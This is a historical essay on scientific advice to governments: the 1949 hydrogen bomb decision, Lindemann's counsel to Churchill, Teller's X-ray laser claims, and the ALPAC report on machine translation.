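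McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's former national security adviser, reconstructed the campaign in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. By mid-October these men had found one another and were pressing their case in the Pentagon. Strauss also had a private route to Truman through an old friend, Sidney Souers, the president's senior national security aide. Through Souers, Truman encouraged Strauss to press for an early decision. Truman had apparently first heard of the Super only that month, according to History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb*.

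### The General Advisory Committee's report

At Strauss's request, the commission put the question to its General Advisory Committee, a panel of outside scientists whose technical advice had almost always prevailed. Robert Oppenheimer chaired it. Eight of its nine members met in Washington on 29 and 30 October, while the ninth, Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) began by asking for more work on battlefield atomic bombs and urgent studies of how to produce more bomb material, so it did not oppose nuclear weapons.

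They then described the Super, in which a fission bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, almost certainly with the help of tritium, a rarer form that ignites more easily. They knew of no experiment short of a full test that could show whether a design would work. Still, they thought that "an imaginative and concerted attack on the problem" had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. Once a design worked, engineers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap. All eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong at that moment.

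The advisers disagreed about how firmly to renounce the hydrogen bomb. Oppenheimer, James Conant and four others wanted an unqualified commitment not to develop it. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other nations to join it in a pledge not to develop the weapon. Fermi and Rabi used harsher language, calling the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their proposal left more room for negotiation.

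McMahon and Strauss, who both wanted the Super, answered these arguments in letters to Truman that autumn, Strauss in his *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949). The table separates the claims by kind.

| Kind of claim | Oppenheimer, Conant and four others | Fermi and Rabi | Replies by McMahon and Strauss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | It is not certain that anyone can make the bomb, or that the Soviets will within a decade | Existing instruments would very probably detect another country's test | Success is highly probable, and learning of a Soviet test would be little use if America were far behind |
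| Military | Atomic bombs could retaliate about as effectively | The existing stockpile is enough to retaliate | One Super could do the work of 23 to 143 atomic bombs |
| Moral | Using it means slaughtering vast numbers of civilians, and American restraint could set an example | Starting to develop it is wrong on ethical principle | One huge explosion is no worse than many smaller ones that do the same damage, and moral arguments will not sway Moscow |

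McMahon saw a contradiction in singling out the Super. If atomic bombs could do the same job, he argued, there was no reason to treat it differently, and if it was in a class of its own, its military value must be decisive. But a weapon can be uniquely destructive and still give its owner little advantage. By the senator's own figures, Moscow covered about 120 square miles and Leningrad 110, so the Soviet Union had few targets big enough to need a Super. The United States had more such cities, and many were ports where a ship could bring the bomb.

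By Calvert's reasoning about biased advisers, a refusal from people who had built the atomic bomb and wanted more atomic bombs should have carried extra weight. McMahon gave Truman a reason to discount the refusal, writing that the opponents were so horrified that they had "lost contact with common sense and reality".

### The same odds, opposite advice

Lilienthal (1949), the commission's chairman, sent Truman a memorandum on 9 November that is reprinted in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States*. All five commissioners accepted that the weapon had a better than even chance of working, would take at least three years to develop, and would probably take the Soviets about as long. Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth nevertheless recommended against developing it at that time. Gordon Dean and Strauss proposed secret talks with Moscow on controlling such weapons,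 followed by development if the talks failed. In his own letter sixteen days later, Strauss left out the talks and asked for the "highest priority".

Strauss also gave better-than-even odds, but the estimates were hardly independent. The commissioners had probably taken the figure from the General Advisory Committee, whose report they attached.

The advisers differed more over how long the bomb would take. The committee estimated five years, the commission at least three and Strauss about two, while McMahon expected success by early 1952. In general, the sooner an adviser thought the bomb could be ready, the more he wanted it. McMahon accused his opponents of stretching the estimate to "dampen feelings of urgency". They could have accused him of shortening it, and Truman had no way to check who was right.

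Smyth, who had written the official account of the wartime project, was unusually frank with Truman about the limits of his advice. He said he had no special competence in predicting how such a decision would affect war and diplomacy, and he doubted that even the wisest people could.

### Seven minutes at the White House

On 19 November Truman appointed Lilienthal, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson as a committee to advise him. The president's naval aide had suggested that they consult people such as Oppenheimer, Conant and the diplomat George Kennan. Instead, less eminent officials from the three agencies did the staff work. Bundy suspects that somebody wanted a process that was easier to control.

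The committee's first meeting, in December, was so contentious that Acheson put off another until he had a text that both Johnson and Lilienthal could accept. His assistant on atomic energy, Gordon Arneson, recalled in an oral history interview with Niel Johnson (1989) that Acheson meanwhile talked at length with Conant, Oppenheimer and Lilienthal, who opposed the hydrogen bomb, but was not persuaded. Acheson could not see why Stalin would follow an American example of restraint, and according to Bundy neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason. Kennan, who did not know how many atomic bombs the United States had, did argue that the Soviet Union would hold back if the United States did, but Acheson rejected this.

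The enthusiasts went to Truman without waiting for the committee. McMahon sent his 5,000-word letter, and Johnson forwarded a paper by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949), who called it "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon alone. The Chiefs wanted to find out whether the weapon was feasible but did not ask for a crash programme, which probably made their advice easier to accept. By 19 January Truman had said that their position "made good sense". Newspapers were starting to discuss the Super, and he wanted to decide before a public debate forced him to.

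The committee met for the second time at 11 o'clock on 31 January. In the *Foreign Service Journal* (1969), Arneson describes how Lilienthal pleaded for a rethink of the whole military posture, then signed the recommendations with the others. They walked to the White House at half past twelve and met with Truman for seven minutes. Truman, who did not read the supporting analysis, cut Lilienthal short and asked, "Can the Russians do it?" Everyone nodded, and Truman said that in that case there was no choice. The quotation comes from Arneson, who probably heard it from Acheson.

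Four days before Truman's decision, Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had attended secret discussions of the Super at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. Bundy thinks the news came too late to influence Truman, though it would have made a decision against the bomb much harder.

In a statement that the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Truman told the public only that the commission would "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons," including the hydrogen bomb. In a letter to Lilienthal the same day, Truman (1950) ordered the commission to find out whether the weapon was feasible and to release no further official information without his approval. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

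### Who was right, and about what

The design the advisers had been arguing about did not work. Hewlett and Duncan, in *Atomic Shield*, the commission's official history, describe declining prospects for the Super at Los Alamos between February and June 1950. Teller and his colleagues had badly underestimated how much tritium it would need. In August, Los Alamos's *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) said it was "still impossible to say" whether any such weapon was feasible.

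In 1951 Teller, building on ideas from the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam, found a different approach. Their design used radiation from a fission bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel before it ignited. The first full test, on 1 November 1952, released about ten megatons.

The General Advisory Committee made the best forecast of the American weapon. The device worked three years after the committee's report, and the United States tested lighter designs in March 1954, within the five years the committee had allowed. Strauss's forecast was about a year too early and McMahon's was some months too early. The committee's members also refused to give odds for any particular design, but judged that a determined search would probably find one. They were right, although none of them foresaw the idea that worked.

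They were less reliable about the Soviet Union. The six members who wanted an unqualified renunciation wrote that it was "by no means certain" that the Soviets would have the weapon within a decade. The Soviets tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953 and a much more powerful design in 1955. The phrase is too vague to count as a failed forecast, but it encouraged readers to think there was plenty of time. As McMahon pointed out, some of the same people had correctly warned in 1945 that the Soviets would soon have an atomic bomb.

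Strauss was right that the Soviets would build the Super but wrong to suggest that they might already be close. Both countries started high-priority programmes at about the same time, and Bundy finds no evidence that Stalin hesitated. Kennan, who had thought Moscow would hold back, later conceded he may have been wrong.

### Whether another choice was possible

Arneson thought that accounts of the quarrel between Oppenheimer and Teller exaggerated its importance, and that the State Department officials involved all saw no real choice. Truman's question supports this view. He asked whether the Soviets could build the Super, which was a technical question, but no adviser disputed that they could. The scientists who opposed the Super lost because Truman did not think their moral and military arguments mattered once he believed the Soviets could build it.

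Strauss and his allies probably affected the timing. According to McMahon, the commission had earlier planned on a Super by about 1958. But the Soviet atomic test would eventually have raised the question without their campaign.

Bundy agrees that Truman chose correctly between the options he saw, but complains that nobody offered a third. The United States could have proposed that neither country test a thermonuclear bomb. A test ban would have needed no inspectors, because American instruments had detected the Soviet atomic test from outside the Soviet Union. It would also have effectively blocked the weapon, since nobody could be sure a design worked without testing it. Fermi and Rabi had suggested most of this in their annex, but there is no record that anyone asked them to explain it further.

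Acheson's committee considered asking the Soviets to give up work on the weapon. It concluded that Moscow would reject inspection, and that an agreement without inspection was not worth having. This is a good objection to banning research, which a country can hide in a laboratory, but a much weaker one to banning tests.

Bundy does not claim that Stalin would have agreed to a test ban. Relations were hostile, and Acheson, Lilienthal and Oppenheimer had all seen the Soviets reject the American plan for atomic control in 1946. Oppenheimer understood the test-ban idea but told Kennan that any plan less strict than the 1946 one would provoke too much opposition inside the government. Vannevar Bush raised the idea with Acheson in 1952, before the first full test, but by then the programme had too much momentum.

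A ban would also have been risky if the Soviets had broken it. In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (Scientific American, 1975), the physicist Herbert York judged that the General Advisory Committee had been basically right. He calculated that the Soviets would probably not have had a true superbomb until 1957 or 1958 if the United States had waited until the Soviet test of 1953. Even in the worst plausible case, they would have had one in 1955, as they did, and the Americans would have had time to catch up. Strauss believed the country would have been at Moscow's mercy. Bundy accepts York's technical case but thinks no president could have survived politically if he had held back alone and the Soviets had then appeared to pull ahead.

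### The price of dissent

After the first tests, critics blamed the bomb's opponents for slowing the work. TIME's *The H-Bomb Delay* described how two Washington reporters attributed "unnecessary delays" partly to opposition inside the government. Yet in March 1950 Truman's three-man committee had found no known way to speed up the test programme further, and the scientists did not yet have a design that worked.

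In 1954 a government board held a hearing on whether Oppenheimer should keep his security clearance. Most of the charges concerned his past links with communists, but one was that he had opposed the hydrogen bomb. TIME's *The Oppenheimer Case* reports that the commission's lawyer, Roger Robb, read him a line from the annex he had signed in 1949: "We believe a super bomb should never be produced." Oppenheimer conceded that this opposed the whole programme, not just a crash effort. Teller testified that he would personally feel "more secure" if the government did not consult Oppenheimer.

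The board's chairman, Gordon Gray, called the charge about the bomb irrelevant, but he wrote that advisers in this field should have a genuine conviction that the country needed "the strongest possible offensive capabilities". Bundy notes that President Eisenhower would have failed this test. The commission, which Strauss now chaired, voted four to one to withdraw Oppenheimer's clearance, with Smyth dissenting.

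The government did not punish everyone who had opposed the Super. Three other signatories of the 1949 report, Oliver Buckley, Lee DuBridge and Rabi, served in turn as chairman of the Science Advisory Committee that Truman set up in 1951. Oppenheimer was more exposed because he had a past that could be used against him, powerful enemies and more influence than the others.

Oppenheimer's enemies used the annex against him, not the technical section, which put the odds of building the bomb at better than even. A scientist who read the transcript of his security hearing could reasonably conclude that it was safe to write down a probability but dangerous to recommend what the government should do about it. If Fermi and Rabi had followed that rule, they would have left out their proposal for a pledge. It is hard to know how many later advisers followed it, because withheld advice rarely leaves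 a record.

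## When one adviser dominates: Lindemann and Teller

Truman heard from physicists on both sides before he decided on the hydrogen bomb, but Winston Churchill took most of his scientific advice from one friend, the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, who became Lord Cherwell in 1941. Four decades later Edward Teller, who had campaigned for the hydrogen bomb in 1949, told officials around President Ronald Reagan that a new kind of laser might destroy the Soviet missile force. Colleagues who knew these subjects well thought both men were far too optimistic. The two cases differ mostly in how far the colleagues' objections reached.

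### Churchill and "the Prof"

Churchill met Lindemann in 1921 and admired his courage. During the First World War, when pilots whose aircraft went into a spin usually died, Lindemann had worked out how to recover, learned to fly, and deliberately spun an aeroplane to test his method. When Churchill returned to government in 1939, Lindemann set up a small statistical office for him. Ruane (2022), a historian of Churchill and the atomic bomb, writes that Lindemann produced more than 2,000 memos for him between 1940 and 1945, often in answer to requests such as "Prof 10 lines please". Churchill's doctor, Lord Moran, could not imagine Churchill listening to any other scientist.

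The economist Roy Harrod, who worked in the office, recalled that it usually briefed Churchill along lines he already favoured. When Lindemann disagreed with Churchill, he kept arguing. According to an article on HistoryNet, Harrod thought this "steady drip, drip" usually worked.

Lindemann was often right. He backed the atomic bomb, and he correctly argued that Germany had far fewer bombers in reserve than British officials believed. But he also backed a scheme to drop mines on parachutes in front of enemy aircraft, and Churchill ordered a million of them before tests in late 1940 showed that they didn't work.

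One of Lindemann's most damaging mistakes concerned the atomic bomb. In the autumn of 1941 Roosevelt suggested a joint project. Lindemann thought that whichever country had the bomb could dictate terms to the world, and he wanted that country to be Britain. Churchill turned the offer down. Ruane writes that most other government scientists considered Lindemann too optimistic about Britain's chances of building a bomb alone, but Churchill did not consult them. A year later Lindemann accepted that Britain needed a partner, but by then the Americans no longer wanted an equal partnership.

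### The arithmetic of the housing paper

In 1941 Lindemann had also arranged a study of whether British bombers were hitting their targets. An official who had worked for him examined photographs from the raids and found that only about a third of the crews who reported attacking a target had come within five miles of it. By early 1942 the navy wanted more of the bombers for the war against submarines, and members of Parliament were asking whether bombing Germany was worthwhile.

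On 30 March 1942 Lindemann sent Churchill a short calculation of how many people British bombers could make homeless. He based it on German raids on Birmingham, Hull and other British towns, where each ton of bombs had on average destroyed 20 to 40 dwellings and made 100 to 200 people homeless. A British bomber made about 14 flights before it was lost, and the new ones would carry about three tons each. He estimated that each new bomber would therefore drop about 40 tons in its lifetime and make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless.

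Lindemann expected factories to build about 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. Together they could drop 400,000 tons, and he assumed that half would land on built-up areas. About 22 million Germans, a third of the population, lived in 58 towns of more than 100,000 people. He concluded that the great majority of these people would lose their homes.

Lindemann ended his argument with morale. He wrote that people seemed to mind losing their house more than losing friends or even relatives. Hull had shown signs of strain when only a tenth of its houses were destroyed, and Germany's big towns would suffer ten times as much. He had little doubt that this "would break the spirit of the people".

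The calculation ignores bombs that would have fallen on houses already in ruins. At 100 to 200 people a ton, 200,000 tons gives 20 to 40 million homeless people in towns that held 22 million. This was a less serious weakness than the tonnage figure, because bombs falling at random would still have left between 60% and 84% of the residents homeless.

Henry Tizard, who had led the prewar committee that developed radar, checked the tonnage figures in April. He expected about 7,000 bombers, because the navy had a claim on some of the planned aircraft and factories usually delivered only 85% of what they promised. He pointed out that if every bomber flew until it was lost, Britain would end with a force no larger than it had started with. He also doubted that crews could find German towns at night against heavy opposition, since the best navigation aid available had a short range and better ones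 would not arrive until 1943.

| Step | Lindemann | Tizard |
|---|---|---|
| Bombers available by mid-1943 | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Total bombs dropped | 400,000 tons | 200,000 tons |
| Share that lands on built-up areas | One half | One quarter |
| Bombs on built-up areas | 200,000 tons | 50,000 tons |
| Damage to each town, compared with Hull | 10 times | 3 or 4 times |

Writers usually say that Tizard found the estimate five times too high, though the tonnages in his note differ by a factor of four. Patrick Blackett, the physicist who ran the navy's operational research (the statistical study of how weapons perform in practice), thought the estimate was about six times too high.

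Tizard accepted that the bombing would do great damage, but he thought it would not be decisive on that scale, and that Britain might "lose the war in other ways" if it neglected the submarine threat. Lindemann replied that he had used the round figure of 10,000 partly to save Churchill from doing arithmetic, and that even three or four times the damage at Hull would be catastrophic. He had given Churchill a forecast that looked like a measurement, and admitted only to Tizard that it was a rough illustration.

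### What the survey found

Robert Boothby, a politician who had served with a bomber squadron, wrote in a memoir that the post-war bombing survey showed the estimate to be ten times too high (quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Frederick Lindemann*). HistoryNet gives the same figure, as did the novelist and civil servant C. P. Snow in a lecture reported in The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Continues Parable of Government Policy* (1960).

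All three probably go back to Blackett. Solly Zuckerman, a scientist who had studied the German raids on Britain, told Lindemann's biographer that the claim first appeared in Blackett's memorial lecture for Tizard (*Letter, SZ to Earl of Birkenhead, 20/5/61*). He added that the American survey's report on housing does not mention Lindemann's overestimate.

Other figures show that the forecast was much too high, though not by how much. American surveyors estimated that Allied bombing had made 7.5 million Germans homeless by the end of the war. Lindemann had forecast that most of 22 million people would be homeless by mid-1943, two years earlier and without counting American bombers. At Lindemann's ratio of people made homeless per ton of bombs, Tizard's 50,000 tons would have made 5 to 10 million people homeless, so even Tizard may have expected too much by that date.

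The claim about morale had less support. Zuckerman and the physicist J. D. Bernal completed their survey of Hull and Birmingham on 8 April, nine days after Lindemann wrote his paper. They found anxiety but no mass antisocial behaviour and no measurable effect on health. The survey did not settle the argument. Bernal (1961), in *Letter, J.D. Bernal to the 'Times', 27/4/61*, recalled that Lindemann took Birmingham's resilience as a reason to bomb German cities much harder.

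### Snow's warning and the replies

Snow made the quarrel famous in lectures at Harvard in 1960. The Harvard Crimson's *Snow Gives First Godkin Lecture* (1960) reported his theme that in advanced societies a handful of men make secret decisions about life and death. He said the minority had been "not only defeated, but squashed", and that people had called Tizard a defeatist.

Snow concluded that a government should never have only one scientist among non-scientists. At first he stressed the danger of a lone scientist with bad judgement. In a postscript two years later he argued that a lone scientist is dangerous "whoever he is", because even the wisest will sometimes be wrong and the non-scientists will not notice.

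The philosopher Toulmin (1962), in *Scientist-Overlord*, accepted that Lindemann's judgement on strategy was poor but doubted that rules could prevent another case like it. Lindemann had power because Churchill listened to him, and no law can stop a prime minister from confiding in a friend. A council of scientists could make its case more forcefully, but it would carry its own risks, and a leader should sometimes be free to reject its advice. Toulmin thought the tragedy was that Churchill judged the advice poorly.

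Langworth's *Frederick Lindemann* defends Churchill on three grounds. The first is that the government had already approved area bombing (attacks on whole towns) in February 1942, before Lindemann wrote. This is broadly right, but the approval was less formal than Langworth suggests. Ministers had accepted the principle in 1941. On 14 February 1942 Churchill agreed to resume full bombing, and the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to aim mainly at the morale of German civilians, especially industrial workers. But the cabinet's Defence Committee never ruled on the plan itself, and a month later the deputies to the service chiefs had still not officially seen the order.

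Second, Langworth points out that Lindemann had brought Tizard, Zuckerman and Bernal to Churchill's attention. He would hardly have done that if he had wanted to be Churchill's only adviser.

The third defence is that Churchill made up his own mind. His private secretary, Jock Colville, wrote that people Churchill liked could seldom persuade him unless their argument impressed him. In 1941, when the head of the air force claimed that 4,000 bombers could win the war in six months, Churchill expressed doubts. In 1942 he let Bomber Command give up six squadrons to help protect shipping, so Lindemann did not get everything he wanted.

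Churchill also wanted an outside opinion, so in April 1942 the government asked a High Court judge, Mr Justice Singleton, to forecast what bombing would achieve in 6, 12 and 18 months. In May the judge reported that he could not decide even how badly the German raids had hurt Britain. He thought bombing would not win the war alone but might prove decisive if the Russians held out. He was neutral and could list the uncertainties, but he had no better way of resolving them than Churchill had. The head of the navy used the report to argue for moving aircraft to the war at sea, while the head of the air force replied that it proved nothing because it reached no conclusions.

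Although Lindemann did not start the bombing of German towns, he probably helped it survive the spring of 1942, when its critics were strongest, by giving ministers a calculation they could follow. The air minister and the head of the air force called it "simple, clear and convincing", but they also told Churchill that it depended on production, losses, accuracy and concentration that Britain had not yet achieved. The air force was not a neutral judge. Baker (1942), in *Minute, J.W. Baker to Norman Bottomley, 2/4/42*, noted with approval that its own estimates were close to Lindemann's, and its planners had also worked from the damage to British cities.

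Roosevelt's offer of a joint atomic project would have been a better example for Snow than the bombing debate, because Churchill heard from only one scientist about the offer. On bombing, Churchill received the objections to Lindemann's view and still sided with him.

### The rocket Lindemann did not believe in

In 1943 Churchill rejected Lindemann's advice about a German long-range rocket, later known as the V-2. Engineers at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast, had successfully flown it on 3 October 1942. *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, says the rocket weighed nearly 13 tons, burned alcohol with liquid oxygen, and flew about 120 miles. By the spring of 1943 British intelligence had reports of it, and Churchill's son-in-law Duncan Sandys was leading an investigation.

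Lindemann doubted the German rocket for engineering reasons, according to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site. He thought liquid fuel was unmanageable, so a long-range rocket would have to use solid fuel. It would then need several stages and launch sites too large to hide, and nobody had seen any such sites. His reasoning was sensible if liquid fuel was unmanageable, but the Germans had solved that problem.

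R. V. Jones, a young physicist in charge of scientific intelligence, made the case that the rocket was real. His report of 26 June 1943, which appears in German History in Documents and Images' *Miracle Weapons* (1943), drew mainly on secret agents, prisoners of war and aerial photographs. Jones concluded that the Germans had certainly been developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde and that the evidence could not have been planted. He thought they still had trouble controlling it in flight and were probably making few of them, and he recommended bombing the site.

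Three days later ministers and advisers met in the Cabinet War Room. Lindemann, playing devil's advocate, suggested that the objects in the photographs were a hoax to distract from some other weapon. Jones's evidence persuaded Churchill, who told his friend Lindemann, "I want no more of your advocatus diaboli!" On the night of 17 August about 600 bombers attacked Peenemünde.

Jones had advantages that Tizard lacked. Lindemann had introduced him to Churchill in June 1940, when Jones worked out that German bombers were following radio beams to their targets, so Churchill knew him and had seen him proved right. Jones could also point to objects on the ground, while Tizard could only offer different assumptions about 1943.

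Lindemann was half right about the other weapon the Germans were testing at Peenemünde, a small pilotless aircraft called the V-1 flying bomb. It reached London in June 1944, months before the first rocket. According to Ruane, Lindemann kept underestimating the rocket into the last year of the war. HistoryNet quotes Jones's view that Churchill's confidence in Lindemann was "far too firm to be shaken".

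### Reagan's speech

Reagan's interest in missile defence predated his presidency. In 1967, as governor of California, he visited Livermore, the weapons laboratory Teller had helped found, and Teller briefed him on the subject. In 1979 he toured the military's warning centre in Colorado and learned that it could detect a Soviet missile but that nothing could stop one. The Republican platform of 1980 called for research on missile defence.

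Teller's favourite project was the X-ray laser. A nuclear bomb would explode in space and power narrow beams of X-rays aimed at enemy missiles in the instant before the blast destroyed the device. In September 1982 he met Reagan at the White House and asked for more support.

Few people knew what Reagan would announce on 23 March 1983. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had told him in February that missile defence should be reconsidered, and a few National Security Council staff then drafted the passage in secret. Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth, a physicist whom Teller had recommended for the post, heard about it only days before the broadcast, as did the secretary of state. Senior Pentagon officials objected when they learned of it, and no scientific panel reviewed the proposal.

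A White House science panel could have helped. *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988), an audit by Congress's General Accounting Office (GAO), records that Livermore staff briefed the panel on the X-ray laser on 17 February 1983. Livermore's target date for making the beam bright enough had slipped by a few years since the previous June.

In the speech, Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete", and said the work might take until the end of the century or longer. He did not mention the X-ray laser. The research programme that followed became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which its critics called "Star Wars".

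Reagan had wanted a missile defence for years, apparently before Teller influenced him. The military chiefs had encouraged him, and he preferred a defence that did not use nuclear weapons, whereas Teller's laser needed a nuclear explosion for every shot. Teller probably helped mainly by making the idea look scientifically respectable. Reagan could tell himself that one of the country's best-known physicists thought a shield possible, and Keyworth, who might have questioned it, owed his job partly to Teller. The speech might well have happened without Teller, though perhaps later or in more cautious language.

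### Teller's letters and Woodruff's

The best-documented claims for the X-ray laser came after the speech. On 22 December 1983, Teller wrote to Keyworth that Livermore had demonstrated such a laser in a nuclear test. He said three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the project was ready for engineering.

Roy Woodruff, the Livermore official in charge of nuclear weapon design, drafted a letter of correction within six days. He wanted to replace the phrase with "solid qualitative agreement", meaning that the results matched the predictions less closely and scientists understood the physics less well. He also wanted to add that the laser was not ready for engineering and that nobody had shown a military use for it. Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, preferred that Woodruff not send the letter, and Woodruff didn't. Batzel thought Keyworth,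 as a physicist, would know that Teller was a "technical optimist".

A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, a senior arms control adviser, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a much more powerful design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one device "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down all the Soviet Union's land-based missiles if they launched within its field of view. Super-Excalibur was mostly theoretical at the time, and nobody had tested it in a nuclear explosion.

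Woodruff drafted another letter, saying that at current funding even Excalibur, the original, weaker design, would not reach its goal that century. With about $150 million a year for several years it might get there sooner, but a complete weapon would then take more years and several billion dollars. He called it "not impossible, but very unlikely" that anyone would ever build something like the desk-sized device.

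Batzel stopped this letter too, because he objected to a laboratory official asking Nitze for money, and suggested that Woodruff talk to Nitze instead. On 7 February 1985 Woodruff spent about two hours going through Teller's letter in detail with Nitze, but left nothing in writing. McFarlane never got a correction, and neither did William Casey, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, after Lowell Wood, a Livermore physicist and ally of Teller, briefed him in April. Woodruff resigned his post that October.

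### The audit and the physicists' verdict

The dispute became public in 1987, when a group opposed to SDI released details of it, and Congressman George Brown asked GAO to investigate. The findings gave little support to either side. GAO found that Livermore's official statements, including Woodruff's own, were similar to most of the claims he had challenged. In January 1984, for example, Woodruff had told Keyworth that two of Teller's three factors were in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions. The laboratory's scientists disagreed about whether Teller's statements were accurate, and most of those who gave an opinion thought that achieving Super-Excalibur within a few years was conceivable, or at least not impossible.

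The auditors had compared Teller's statements with the laboratory's own, which is a poor test of whether either was true. The laboratory's estimates had assumed budgets it never received. The laboratory also began using the Super-Excalibur goal in its presentations shortly after Teller wrote his letters, so their agreement may partly reflect his influence. The auditors did not examine the desk-sized device, because it was only a possible use of a theoretical concept. When Congress asked Batzel in 1986 whether any data supported it, he said there were none, and he later told the auditors that no data refuted it either.

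An earlier audit, GAO (1986), was more sceptical about the science. It called the X-ray laser a research programme with "many unresolved issues" and reported that Livermore scientists had questioned the accuracy of some test data. In 1989 Congressman Pete Stark called the 1988 report biased and asked the auditors to retract it, but they refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

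The American Physical Society gave the clearest public assessment in April 1987. Its study group, which had access to secret information, looked at lasers and particle beams for missile defence. The group judged that even in the best circumstances it would take a decade or more of intensive research just to know whether such weapons could work. It said researchers still had to confirm many of the physical ideas behind the X-ray laser before anyone could assess it as a defence.

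Nobody built the weapon. By 1993, when the Clinton administration renamed the SDI office, the government had spent about $30 billion on the whole programme, only a small part of it on X-ray lasers, and had put no defensive weapons in space.

### Reykjavik

SDI affected diplomacy long before it produced any hardware. At Reykjavik in October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, discussed eliminating all ballistic missiles, and even all nuclear weapons, within ten years. Gorbachev insisted that the United States confine SDI research to the laboratory for that decade. Reagan refused, and the summit ended without an agreement.

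Six months later the physicists reported that it would take about ten years to learn whether the beam weapons would work. Reagan might therefore have given up little by accepting the ten-year limit, although it would also have stopped tests of simpler interceptors. Even with better information he might have refused, because he saw the shield as a moral cause and had promised it to the public. The agreement might also have collapsed later, since the idea of giving up the missiles alarmed American military leaders and European allies. In 1987 Gorbachev stopped making limits on SDI a condition for a treaty on medium-range missiles, which the two leaders signed that December.

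Nitze, who negotiated at Reykjavik, had heard both Teller's case and Woodruff's. In February 1985, thirteen days after Woodruff's briefing, he said publicly that the United States should deploy defences only if they could survive an attack and cost less than the extra missiles needed to overwhelm them. There is no evidence that Woodruff gave him the idea, but Nitze was one of the few senior officials who had heard an insider's doubts, and he set the strictest public test for the programme.

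### Who could contradict the adviser

| Claim | Who could contradict it | How soon | With what data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bombing could make a third of Germans homeless (1942) | Tizard and Blackett, in writing to ministers or senior officials | Within weeks | Production plans, navigation tests, raid surveys | The bombing continued |
| Germany had no long-range rocket (1943) | Jones and Sandys, face to face with Churchill | Within days of Jones's report | Photographs, agents, prisoners | Churchill overruled Lindemann |
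| An X-ray laser could stop Soviet missiles (1983–84) | Woodruff, if his director agreed; later, outside physicists | About six to eight weeks in private, over two years in public | Secret nuclear tests, few of them | Nitze and Keyworth heard his doubts; McFarlane and Casey did not |

Lindemann was much closer to Churchill than Teller was to Reagan, yet Lindemann's claims met stronger opposition. Tizard and Jones worked for other parts of the government and did not need his permission to disagree. Britain was also at war, so events tested some of the forecasts within two years. Woodruff, by contrast, worked in the same laboratory as Teller, and their director decided whose letters went out. Teller's forecast had no firm date by which it could be proved wrong, and scientists without security clearances could not see the test results.

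After the 1988 audit, Energy Secretary John Herrington responded to questions about Woodruff's claims. The Los Angeles Times summed up his answer in the headline *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*.

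## Official verdicts on AI, 1966 to 1993

Governments relied on advisers' forecasts of AI long before officials spoke of AGI. In 1966 the American ALPAC report found no immediate prospect of useful machine translation, and in 1973 the British mathematician James Lighthill was almost as pessimistic about much of AI. Both judged the methods of their day fairly well, and research in both fields shrank after their reports. From 1981 other advisers warned that Japan was about to build intelligent computers. The United States and Britain responded with programmes worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which missed most of their targets.

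### The ALPAC report

For about ten years the Department of Defense, the CIA and the National Science Foundation had paid researchers to make computers translate, mainly from Russian into English. Nelson (1967) recalled in *Science* that Soviet work on the problem had attracted considerable American interest in the 1950s. In October 1963 the foundation's director, acting for all three agencies, asked the National Academy of Sciences to form an advisory committee. The Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) first met in April 1964 under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. Hutchins (1996) points out in *ALPAC* that two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned with it.

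ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) first considered whether the government needed machine translation. One government service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month. The report also compared prices and speeds.

| Source of translation | Cost per 1,000 words | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Air Force machine, with human editing | $36 | 109 days on average |
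| Air Force's outside contractors | $33 | 65 days, plus 1.3 days per 1,000 words |
| Joint Publications Research Service (human) | $16 | 50 pages in 15 days |

The last price is per 1,000 English words, while the others are per 1,000 Russian words. Russian text usually gets longer when translated into English, so the gap is a little smaller than it looks, but the human service was still by far the cheapest.

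Raw machine output was also hard to read. In one test on physics papers, readers were 21% slower with it than with a human translation, and their comprehension was 29% lower. One program, translating a list of seeds used in space experiments, printed "onion/bow" between the peas and the pine tree, because Russian has one word for onion and bow. A human translator would see that the list was about plants and choose "onion", but the program lacked the knowledge to do so.

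Pierce's committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" and thought a sudden success very unlikely. Victor Yngve, who ran the project at MIT, told Pierce he was convinced that fully automatic translation would one day be feasible, but that the date was "anybody's guess". The committee recommended supporting computational linguistics, the study of language with computers, as a science, and Pierce suggested spending $2.5–3 million a year on it.

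The committee put past government spending on machine translation at $19.8 million, including $11.9 million from the Department of Defense. Hutchins thinks $12–13 million is closer, because much of the Air Force money probably went on computer equipment. Troike (1976) wrote in *The Future of MT* that the report led to the "virtual elimination" of government support, and the researcher Winfred Lehmann recalled in *Machine Translation Resurrected* that funding was "abruptly cut off".

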